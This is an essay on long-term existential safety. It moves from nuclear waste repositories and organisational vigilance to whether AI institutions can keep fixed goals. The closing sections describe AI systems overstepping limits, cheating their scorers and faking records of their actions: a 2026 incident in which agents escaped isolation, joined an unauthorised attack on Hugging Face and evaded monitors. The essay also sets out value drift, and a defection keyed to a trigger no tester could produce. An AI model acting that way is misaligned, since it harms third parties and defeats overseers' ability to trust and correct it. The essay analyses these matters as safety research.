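Yucca Mountain has never received any nuclear waste. According to OKDIARIO's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*, Congress chose the site in 1987 and the government spent nearly $15 billion on it. When the Department of Energy moved to end the project, government auditors found that the department gave no technical or safety reason. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows, but its licensing is suspended. Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’* reports that in July 2026 the department announced preliminary agreements with five other states that might host nuclear sites. The department told a reporter that Congress would probably have to change the law. Meanwhile, the spent fuel stays in storage that people have to guard.

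Sweden began building its repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark in January 2025 and expects to bury the first fuel in the late 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Suedia a început construirea complexului*. A Swedish campaign group, MKG, has gone to court to demand more safety checks, citing research from Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology on copper corrosion. taz's *Endlagersuche in Skandinavien* (2026) reports that some corrosion experts fear leaks after only a hundred years, while the waste will be dangerous for about 100,000.

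Experiments can help settle this dispute. Uniform corrosion would have to remove half a millimetre of copper a year to get through the canister in a century. For the canister to last 100,000 years, the rate must be less than a thousandth of that. Over twenty years, the copper would lose a centimetre in the first case and less than a hundredth of a millimetre in the second, a difference that is easy to measure. Pits and cracks are harder to rule out, because they can go through metal that has lost very little of its thickness.

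Finland is furthest ahead in disposing of spent nuclear fuel. On 22 October 2026 its government gave the company Posiva a licence to operate Onkalo, the first spent-fuel repository to receive an operating licence. OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026) reports that it will hold about 3,300 canisters and operate into the 2120s, after which Posiva will seal it and the state will take over responsibility. Posiva has given no opening date, and the nuclear regulator, STUK, must inspect the site before work can start.

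According to STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, the main difficulty remaining in December 2025 was that Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with another kind and still had to show how the change would affect long-term safety. By then STUK, the regulator, had missed three deadlines, partly because of such changes. In August 2026 it declared the safety requirements met but asked Posiva to update the long-term safety case within ten years (*Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle*, 2026). So the repository will depend on a careful organisation for its first century, although it should eventually need no one to look after it.

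### The release in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), an American repository for waste from nuclear weapons, had an accident during that early period. It lies in a bed of salt more than 600 metres underground and opened in March 1999. On 14 February 2014, a drum burst there. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015) records low levels of internal contamination in 21 workers and traces of plutonium and americium outside the site. The repository took no more waste for almost three years.

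An independent technical team traced the release to one drum whose contents were chemically incompatible, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2015). Workers at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory that packed the drum, had used an organic cat litter to soak up liquid in waste containing nitrate salts. The litter reacted with the salts and heated the drum until it burst.

Other safeguards had weakened before the accident. In 2008, managers stopped classifying the ventilation system as important for safety and reclassified it as ordinary equipment, not needed to protect workers in a radiological accident, according to NucNet's *WIPP report says radioactive release was preventable*. When the drum burst, some contaminated air leaked past the filters. Investigators also blamed a decline in safety programmes and safety culture (U.S. Department of Energy, 2019).

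The campaign group WISE International argues that the leak might never have happened if the government had not disbanded WIPP's independent scientific watchdog in 2004. It might well have objected to the change in the ventilation system, but it is less clear that it would have noticed when a laboratory hundreds of kilometres away switched to a new brand of cat litter.

The accident does not refute the long-term case for WIPP. That case concerns the time after people have sealed the shafts, when the salt should slowly close around the waste without help from fans or filters. A drum was about as likely to burst in 2014 whether or not the salt will hold for 10,000 years, so the burst is almost no evidence about the salt. It is evidence about the people involved, and the long-term case relies on some of them for facts such as what is in the drums. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded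 that WIPP still complied with its regulations.

### Whether organisations can stay careful

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so local staff need the freedom to improvise. Tight coupling makes trouble spread too fast for people to step in, which requires central control and strict obedience. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both, and he concluded that people should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

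On this view, extra safeguards can make things worse, because they add complexity. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes an example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

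A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to avoid such disasters. On American aircraft carriers, they found crews who trained constantly, checked each other's work and let junior sailors halt a landing if they saw a problem. Authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Carriers replace their whole crew every few years, and the group thought this helped, because the constant teaching kept people alert and spread lessons through the fleet. If they are right, an organisation can replace its staff without becoming less safe.

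Perrow claims that accidents will happen eventually and the Berkeley group claims that they can be rare, so both could be right about the organisations they studied. That difference matters less over thousands of years. An organisation that averaged one disaster every thousand years would be more careful than any we know of, but it would almost certainly have one within 10,000 years. Carrier crews also get far more practice than people who guard against an existential catastrophe. They land planes every day and see at once when something goes wrong. People watching for an engineered plague might work their whole careers without a real case.

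Success can make people careless. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to accept damage to rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters. The design allowed for no erosion of the seals, but engineers found some after the second flight, in 1981. They judged the damage acceptable because the shuttle had returned safely, and later successes led them to accept worse damage. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She stressed that most of those involved were following the rules and did not think they were gambling.

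The space shuttle made 24 safe flights before *Challenger* broke up. By the 3/T rule, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about one in eight, so they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. In 2003 NASA lost *Columbia* after falling foam damaged its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. NASA had not stayed careful for even twenty years after *Challenger*, one of the most famous accidents in engineering.

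People stay vigilant longer when the danger keeps returning. Dutch water boards have maintained dikes since the thirteenth century and have faced high water every few years. But even they let some dikes become too weak. Engineers had warned about this before the flood of 1953, which killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The Dutch then built much stronger defences.

Regulators expect much less for dangers that seldom return. The US rules for WIPP, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, let analysts count on guards and fences for only a hundred years after closure. AI systems might keep watch without getting bored or retiring, provided their goals did not gradually change.

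### Protection that needs nobody

Passive protection, such as rock and copper, keeps working after people have forgotten about it. It suits nuclear waste because the waste stays where it is, cannot adapt to the barrier and becomes less dangerous with time. Few existential dangers are like that. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not decay, and a hostile government can study a fixed defence until it finds a way around it. Passive protection also cannot respond to discoveries. If critics of the copper canisters turn out to be right after the Swedes have sealed Forsmark, people will have to dig down to the canisters to fix the problem.

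Active protection can adapt, but it fails when people stop providing it. Suppose that once a century a threat arises that would end humanity unless a certain safeguard is working. If the safeguard lapses for ten years in every thousand, the risk is about 1% per century. To keep the risk to 7 in 100 million, the safeguard would have to be down for less than four minutes a century. With two safeguards that lapse independently, each could be down for about ten days a century. But a war or an economic collapse could stop both at once, and would probably also make an attack more likely.

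No human organisation has come close to that standard, so a civilisation that relied on active protection alone would probably not last. It could do much better if it also had passive protection that worked when active protection failed. Some modern reactors, for example, can cool themselves for 72 hours without power or operators, which gives people time to restore both. Food reserves and self-sufficient settlements could similarly keep people alive for years, giving a civilisation time to rebuild a failed defence. Existential safety needs active protection against dangers that change or fight back, and enough passive protection to make any lapse survivable.

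Inspectors can partly assess whether people can sustain protection by testing safeguards without warning and checking whether the results get worse as time passes since the last disaster. In 2015, fourteen years after the attacks of September 2001, undercover agents got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. If disease-monitoring centres or weapons inspectors passed such tests for a century without a real emergency, and recovered quickly after wars and changes of government, that would be good evidence that people can stay vigilant long after a disaster has passed from memory.

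The length of the longest lapse matters as much as the number of lapses. If passive protection could keep people safe for twenty years, only longer interruptions in active protection would leave them exposed. Historians could check how often long-lived institutions, such as monasteries, universities and water boards, have stopped their main work for more than twenty years. The shrine at Ise has had such an interruption, even though people have cared about it for thirteen centuries.

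## Whether new kinds of danger stop appearing

Even a perfectly maintained safeguard protects only against the dangers its builders had in mind. If no new dangers appear, a civilisation can eliminate the existing ones one by one. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity per century, and people eliminate one every century. Humanity then has about a 58% chance of surviving until all ten are gone. But if a new danger of the same size replaces each one eliminated, the risk stays near 10% a century, and the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

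Humanity could survive a stream of new dangers if each were weaker, rarer or better managed than the last. If one new danger appeared each century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting a billion years if each danger had, on average, about a 7 in 100 million chance of ending humanity before people controlled it. Dangers that keep getting rarer are much easier to survive, for the same reason that MacAskill's ever-longer periods of security can add up to a long future.

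### When people noticed

The record of recognised dangers is short, partly because people started looking recently. Moynihan writes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the idea of human extinction is only a few centuries old. The dates in this table are rough, and the warnings are prominent early ones, not always the first.

| Danger | When it became possible | Early warning | Notice |
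|---|---|---|---|
| Impact winter | Before humans existed | 1980 | None |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 (first bomb) | 1955 | 10 years late |
| Nuclear winter | 1950s | 1983 | About 30 years late |
| Engineered pandemics | 1970s | 1955 | About 20 years early |
| Misaligned AI | 2020s at the earliest | 1951 | About 70 years early |
| Mirror bacteria | 2030s to 2050s (forecast) | 2024 | 10 to 30 years early |

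Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make craters, as Ord recounts in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. In 1980 the Alvarezes, a father and son, proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk* dates the discovery of supervolcanoes to the early 1970s. Ord sees no particular sign that people are running out of natural dangers to find. But humanity's long survival already limits how high the total risk from nature could be, including the risk from undiscovered dangers, whereas a new technology can add to the total risk humanity faces.

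Physicists had little notice of nuclear weapons. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he reportedly meant ten per cent. Within four years he was running the first reactor. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that nuclear war could bring "universal death", according to The New York Review of Books. They were thinking mainly of fallout. The writer Jonathan Schell argued in 1982 that the worst harm might come from damage to the ozone layer, and a year later Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky for years and ruin harvests. By then the world's arsenals were close to their peak. Governments had known for decades that the weapons were terrible, but not how they might kill most of the people who survived the explosions.

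Russell also told Einstein that biological warfare would one day pose the same threat, long before scientists first spliced DNA from different organisms in 1972. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control eventually.

The latest case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose proteins, DNA and other molecules are mirror images of natural ones. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) called for broad discussion of them. Two of the 38 scientists behind the warning write in Think Global Health that such bacteria could resist many of the body's immune defences, that someone could build them within 10 to 30 years, and that they could pose an extraordinary threat. Some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists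 Warn* reports that the scientists feared for ecosystems as well as for people.

People have often imagined a dangerous technology before it existed, but have been much slower to notice indirect effects such as nuclear winter. The table overstates their foresight because it leaves out any danger that nobody has noticed yet. An early warning may also reach hardly anyone. A Swedish chemist calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, but few people regarded this as a serious risk until the 1980s.

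### Ord's one in thirty

In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of those in his book, including nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI. He also observes that more recently discovered risks tend to be larger. With this history in mind, he estimates a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen human-made dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

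That equals his estimate for engineered pandemics and is a fifth of his total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, notes that he gives a separate estimate of 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers that people have already foreseen. These are lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

The 1 in 30 figure can't be calculated from the history. Ord presents it as a judgement that could easily be three times too high or too low, and the forum post expresses doubt that anyone can know even the order of magnitude. That doubt seems justified. The pattern of growing danger is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has had time to discredit the newest fears. For example, the fear that a collider would make strangelets looks much less serious now than it did when it was new.

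But the exact figure hardly matters for claims about long survival. If a risk of 1 in 30 recurred every century, humanity would have a 71% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 3% chance of lasting ten thousand. Even if Ord's figure were a hundred times too high, the chance of lasting a million years would be only about 4%.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a method for a similar problem, which Good published in 1953. Someone has made N observations, and N₁ of the kinds observed have turned up exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen kind is

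N₁/N.

If a trap contains 200 butterflies, and 14 of them are the only members of their species in the trap, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 14/200, or 7%. This is because any of the 200 could equally well have arrived last, and the last arrival would have been the first of its species only if it was one of those 14.

For existential catastrophes, N is zero, so the formula is undefined. Counting recognised dangers instead makes the estimate depend on how they are grouped. If asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, misaligned AI and mirror bacteria are five different kinds, each has appeared once, and the estimated chance that the next danger will be a new kind is 100%. If mirror bacteria and engineered pandemics are both "engineered organisms", the estimate falls to 60%. If the only kinds are "natural" and "human-made", it is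 20%.

Better categories wouldn't fix the method's other problems. It assumes that every observation comes from the same mixture of kinds of danger, but inventors keep adding new ones. It estimates how often a new kind will appear, but not how deadly it will be. Survivors also can never have observed the deadliest kind, a limitation that applies to the record of past disasters too.

The reasoning works well for asteroids. Astronomers estimate how many they have missed from how the rate of new finds changes as they keep scanning the sky. They think that about 46 of the roughly 920 near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across are still missing. But the asteroids all existed before the search began, and finding them doesn't create more.

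### Why dangers might run out

Ord suggests that there may be only a limited number of new human-made risks. *What is existential security* quotes him saying that humanity might reach a technological ceiling and stop introducing them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* uses Bostrom's term *technological maturity* for the point when people have invented all major technologies. A civilisation at that point would face no more transitions caused by its own inventions.

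If only a finite number of dangerous transitions remain, humanity can survive them all without reducing the risk in each to zero. For example, if a thousand remain and each carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of existential catastrophe, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving them all.

The argument that new kinds of danger will eventually stop appearing rests mainly on physics. The universe seems to run on a small number of laws, and there are only so many ways to release energy or handle information. If so, people should eventually find all the important ones. One reason for caution is that people have wrongly announced the end of discovery before. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Aristotle believed that "almost everything has been found out". Discoveries continued for at least another 2,300 years, though Aristotle, unlike modern physicists,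 didn't have even a partial theory of what discoveries were possible.

A more serious difficulty is that a few laws permit an enormous number of combinations. A viral genome of 30,000 letters has about 10^18,000 possible sequences. Nearly all of them would do nothing, but there are too many to ever check, so a civilisation could know every principle of biology and still meet a pathogen it had not foreseen.

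The number of defences needed may be much smaller than the number of dangers. A vaccine works against one virus or a few relatives, but a fine enough filter stops particles of a given size whatever their genes. Boiling would kill mirror bacteria as surely as ordinary ones, because heat damages mirror-image molecules just as much. A civilisation that relied on such general defences wouldn't have to examine every combination. These defences have limits, since boiling isn't practical for soil, and some dangers can get past a filter by persuading a person to open it. Still, this seems to be the best argument that new dangers could become harmless even if they never stopped appearing.

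### What maturity would leave

Technological maturity would end the risk that comes from change (transition risk), but not the risk that builds up for as long as a condition lasts (state risk). The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) that the nuclear threat "will always be with us", because it rests on public scientific ideas from the 1930s. Those ideas would still exist after invention ended.

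Suppose that each of the thousand transitions also leaves behind a state risk of one in a million per century. Together, these risks give the mature world a 1 in 1,000 risk per century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another million years. Nobody knows whether the best possible defences are better than the best possible weapons. Maturity helps only if they are, and if people keep the defences in place.

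A civilisation would also have trouble telling that it was mature. If it went a thousand years without a major invention, it could conclude from the 3/T rule only that the rate of such inventions was probably below about three per thousand years.

Adversaries could also keep creating new dangers after invention stops. The rules of chess have hardly changed in five centuries, yet players still find new ways to win. Van Valen found that extinction rates were steady, and proposed that species don't get safer with age because their rivals and parasites keep evolving too. Human enemies can even learn from attempts to restrain them. According to Wiblin and colleagues, an early treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme in the Second World War, because the programme's founders reasoned that a weapon worth banning must be worth having. A dominant institution might end this contest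 by leaving no rival able to compete, but it would bring dangers of its own.

One possible danger from physics is *vacuum decay*. Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, some region could drop to a lower state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Calculations based on the known particles suggest that the wait for this would be vastly longer than the present age of the universe, but an undiscovered particle could change that result. Without relying on such calculations, Tegmark and Bostrom put an upper limit of about one per billion years on the rate of natural disasters of this sort. At that maximum rate, the chance of surviving a billion years would be 37%. No defence could stop the decay once it started, though people in galaxies far enough away might escape, because the expansion of space would keep it from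 ever reaching them.

Other civilisations could also bring weapons or ideas that people would be unprepared for, however mature their own civilisation had become. The best models known to Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a meeting is billions of years away. If so, this danger matters for a future of trillions of years but hardly at all for one of a million.

For any period up to a billion years, vacuum decay and aliens probably set a very low floor on the risk, if any. Old weapons and clever enemies could set a much higher floor, but the danger from them depends on what people do.

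### Competence in place of foresight

Ord's reply to all this is that people don't need to foresee new dangers if they manage or avoid each one from the start. If a danger has a hazard rate h and people take D years to control it, the chance that it ends humanity first is

1 − e^(−hD).

General competence would help by shortening D. Astronomers took 31 years after the Alvarez hypothesis to catalogue 90% of the large near-Earth asteroids. That delay carried little risk, because the chance of an impact by an asteroid of one to ten kilometres in those years was only about 1 in 19,000. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe over the same period would have been 27%.

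Nuclear weapons are the clearest failure. The United States used them within seven years of the discovery of fission, an arms race followed, and the arsenals still exist. Genetic engineering went better at first. Biologists agreed on a voluntary pause in 1974 and met the next year at Asilomar in California to write safety rules, before any accident forced them to. But those rules dealt with laboratory mistakes and did little about people who might want to cause a pandemic.

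Mirror bacteria may be the best example so far of avoiding a danger entirely. Astrobiology's *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) describes plans for meetings in France, Britain and Singapore during 2025 to test the findings and discuss prevention. But success here would depend on having foreseen the danger, so it would tell us little about whether people can avoid dangers they don't foresee. The case is also easy, because the bacteria are very hard to make and few people would lose much by giving them up. People foresaw the danger from AI seventy years ahead, and Ord still gives a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from it.

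Ord himself gives two reasons to doubt that competence will be enough. He told Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that risks will arise "at an ever greater pace" as humanity becomes more powerful. He also expects only a modest response this century. He would put the total risk at about one in three if people carried on mostly ignoring the risks, so his estimate of one in six assumes that their efforts will halve it. Reducing the unforeseen part alone from 1 in 30 to 7 in 100 million would require cutting it by a factor of nearly 500,000.

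Some surprises would also leave no time for a response. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that it might set off a reaction that would burn the air or the oceans. Had it done so, no institution could have stepped in afterwards. Competence against that kind of danger has to include checking beforehand, which is a form of foresight.

People don't have to foresee dangers very far ahead, though. The scientists of 1930 would have failed to foresee the next hundred years, but Turing, Russell and the biologists of 2024 saw dangers ten years ahead or more. A civilisation that always looked a few decades ahead, and could agree to wait when it saw a danger, might never need a list of every danger in the next million years. Agreeing to wait is probably harder than looking ahead, but this version of Ord's reply is more believable than one in which people simply cope with whatever happens.

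### Trends in discovery and response

Ord has suggested plotting dangers by the date of their discovery to see whether few remain to be found. A falling rate of discovery would be evidence of this only if people were still searching as hard as before. One way to estimate how many dangers remain is to have separate teams list the ones they can think of. If one team names 20 serious dangers, another names 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15/12, or 25. The teams have named 23 between them, so about two are missing. This estimate will be too low if the teams have the same education, because they will overlook the same things. Two teams in 1930 might have produced identical lists that left out nuclear fission. Repeating the exercise every ten years and counting the dangers that were on none of the earlier lists would be more informative.

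If large, well-funded searches found no new human-made danger as serious as mirror bacteria during several decades of rapid invention, that would favour the view that new dangers eventually stop appearing. Finding a grave danger in something already widely used would count heavily against that view, because people would again have been exposed for years without knowing.

We can measure how well people respond to new dangers by how long before a danger becomes possible they notice it, and how long they then take to control it. If people notice each new danger earlier and control it faster than the last, Ord's reply will look much stronger. Mirror bacteria should provide a result by the 2050s. If laboratories everywhere become able to make them and none does, people will have chosen not to build a dangerous technology that they could have built. If an army or even one careless company makes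 them after such an early warning, when they are so easy to give up, it would be hard to expect more restraint with technologies that people badly want.

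## Whether AI systems could hold a fixed purpose indefinitely

People who wanted to hold back a dangerous technology forever would have to persuade each new generation to keep doing so. An institution made of AI systems might avoid this difficulty if the systems kept the purpose their makers gave them. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this premise than of any other in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, because they can't show that a system would keep applying a stored purpose in the same way as it learned about a changing world.

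### How a perfectly stored goal can change

Digital error correction does not protect against changes that occur while a program runs correctly. An AI system with real responsibilities must learn facts and adjust its habits of thought, and this learning may alter its goals, a change known as *value drift*.

An AI system ordered to keep humanity alive might learn, centuries later, that people can copy a human brain into a computer. If it came to count the copies as people, it might see no harm in letting the last human bodies die. The wording of its orders would be the same, but its concept of humanity would have shifted. Finnveden and colleagues consider such shifts especially hard to deal with.

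Drift would be a smaller problem if engineers could keep a system's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, for example as a formula that learning never changes. Humans, the only general intelligence we know well, don't seem to work like that. Our values are spread across many habits and intuitions, and they change with hunger, age, social pressure and argument. Finnveden and colleagues think evolution favoured some of this flexibility, and that developers who understood training well enough could leave much of it out of AI systems. Any useful system would still need to take in new information, though.

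Drift can also be hard to tell from learning. A system charged with protecting democracy has not drifted if it comes to oppose a voting machine after finding a flaw in it. Finnveden and colleagues would suspect drift if a system's aims plainly contradicted its original values, or if an earlier version of the system would reject those aims when given a fair summary. Another warning sign would be a conclusion that depended on the order in which the arguments were presented.

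### Resets, supervisors and votes

One remedy is to restart a system often from a saved state that its makers have tested thoroughly. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of drifting from its purpose. With yearly resets, it would spend about 0.5% of its time in a drifted state, and with daily resets about 0.0014%. But unless drift takes long experience to develop, resets don't prevent it, and the system would still drift about 10,000 times over a million years. If each episode had a one-in-a-million chance of doing permanent harm before the next reset, the chance of avoiding such harm would be 99% over a million years and almost zero over a billion.

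Resetting an AI system works only if the saved state was sound, because each reset restores any flaw in it. Resetting also erases what the system has learned since that state was saved. An AI judge restored from the first century would need a long briefing before ruling on a case in the ten-thousandth, and the briefing could mislead it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running several copies, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and comparing their rulings. They warn that treating AI systems this way could be seriously wrong if the systems matter morally.

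Some work needs long experience, so other systems would have to supervise it. In one example, an AI engineer spends a long time on a design, while copies that have thought about it much less must approve each new idea. Such supervisors couldn't judge every decision, but they might be able to stop a catastrophic one. This assumes that they can recognise the danger without learning whatever caused the drift. A supervisor that has to follow all of a persuasive bad argument to reject it may be persuaded too. Tools for reading a system's internal workings might reveal that its goals have changed without revealing why, but it is uncertain how well they would work on systems this capable.

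Supervisors could also test systems in simulated emergencies. A disloyal system might pass every test and misbehave only when it received something that no tester could produce, such as the two prime factors of a certain 617-digit number. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is far beyond present computers, so their appearance would show that the situation was real. The institution would have to watch its systems closely whenever they encountered something so unusual.

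A majority vote among copies can remove random drift, but it doesn't help with an experience that affects every copy in the same way. Suppose 1% of situations each mislead nine in ten copies, and the rest mislead none. A single copy is wrong in 0.9% of cases and a majority of five in 0.99%, so voting makes errors slightly more common. If each copy was wrong just as often, but independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only about once in 140,000 cases.

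The forum post *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* argues that AI systems' behaviour would gradually drift towards favouring the conditions that their own hardware needs. Having copies vote would not correct this, since they would all drift together. But selection requires variation, and Finnveden and colleagues expect exact copying, resets and supervision to leave very little of it.

An institution could also avoid whatever causes drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using weak AI systems to recognise a troublesome argument and keep it away from the other AI systems. If a decision depended on that argument, the institution could choose an inferior but safe option. A very cautious institution could stop all work in philosophy, or all technological change. It would then have little left to learn, but it would also be unlikely to discover that its values were mistaken. An institution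 that allowed open-ended reflection might give up its founding purpose for good reasons. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such institutions might all end up behaving similarly. If so, an institution could keep an arbitrary purpose only by refusing to think certain questions through.

### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that any solution could work forever. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that people may keep the next few generations of systems safe, but the systems will keep learning, eventually modify themselves and encounter people who want to misuse them. Attackers need to find only one weakness, and humanity won't get a second chance. Lasting safety would require the most complex software ever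 made to start without bugs and stay free of them for a hundred years or more.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument as a list of premises, two of which concern proof. One is that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it. The other is that a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, where a proof about the original program would not apply.

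The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine, but no known law sets a minimum risk for every change that a system makes to itself. Endless modification makes failure certain only if the risks add up without limit. For example, if a system's first modification has a 1 in 100 chance of being fatal, its chance of avoiding a fatal one depends on how the risk changes afterwards:

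| Risk of the nth modification | After 1,000 | After 1 million | After 1 billion | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 every time | 0.004% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0 |
| 1 in (100 × n) | 93% | 87% | 81% | 0 |
| 1 in (100 × n²) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the second row, failure is certain eventually, as Yampolskiy claims. But the system is more likely than not to avoid it for about 7 × 10^29 modifications. A system that modified itself a million times a second for a billion years would make only about 3 × 10^22. So an improvement too slow to prevent failure forever could still be enough for any period discussed so far, as long as it continued.

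The risk might not fall at all, because even if systems get better at checking their successors, the successors may also become harder to check. Yampolskiy thinks defenders can keep up for a while, until the gap in intelligence becomes too large.

A dominant institution might escape this contest by relying on systems of roughly human ability, banning more capable ones and making only a limited number of modifications. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), which deals mainly with the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, does not rule this out. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He also thinks that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. A permanent ban could prevent that, but the systems enforcing it would have to be far more complicated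 than a noughts-and-crosses program.

Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, though nobody has shown every version of it to be unsolvable either. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can become safer but never 100% safe, and that anything less is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. By that standard no future would be safe enough, because a world without advanced AI would still face other dangers.

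Another forum post, *Designing for perpetual control*, raises a different version of the argument, about whether a machine that never stops learning must eventually become unsafe if only a tiny fraction of the ways it could change are safe. It would if it changed at random. But programmers improve ordinary programs, even though most random edits would ruin them, because they choose their edits and test them. A reader replying to the post pointed out that humanity also never stops learning, so the same reasoning would apply to people.

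### AI systems in 2026

Nobody has built an institution like the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, but AI companies now run large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in a test of hacking skill. METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, describes the test in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

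OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the program that scored them. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

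Voting fails in a situation like this because almost any five of those 533 agents would have approved the attack by majority vote. Most of the agents were probably copies of one model. *Brief independent investigation*, a summary by Redwood Research, which had a researcher on the inquiry, attributes only about 5% of the activity to a second model. But a forum discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes one agent that called the attack malicious and refused to take part.

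The figure of 700 out of 1,200 doesn't measure how often isolated copies make the same mistake, because these agents were influencing one another and the figure leaves out the tens of thousands that never joined the message board. But many of them had started looking for ways to cheat before they made contact, so communication doesn't fully explain their behavior. Finnveden and colleagues propose that copies should discuss difficult decisions together. Collecting their separate votes first would be safer.

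The incident also exposed weaknesses in the other remedies. Resetting an agent to an earlier state would have left its messages on the board for others to read. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly, so a fresh start gave little protection. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. These were small tests of a method for deceiving the scoring program, and the AI systems searching the transcripts missed some of them. The breakdown of isolation therefore weakened resets, votes and supervision together, making it a common-cause failure.

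Long operation can also reveal faults that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring some access. This supports frequent resets, because an institution can test a day's work many times before relying on it, but not a thousand years' work.

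Companies have begun to adopt safety cases from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any advanced training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These documents should cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI presents full safety cases as a distant goal and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity.

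In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that the company had held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on monitoring and on keeping models away from the live internet.

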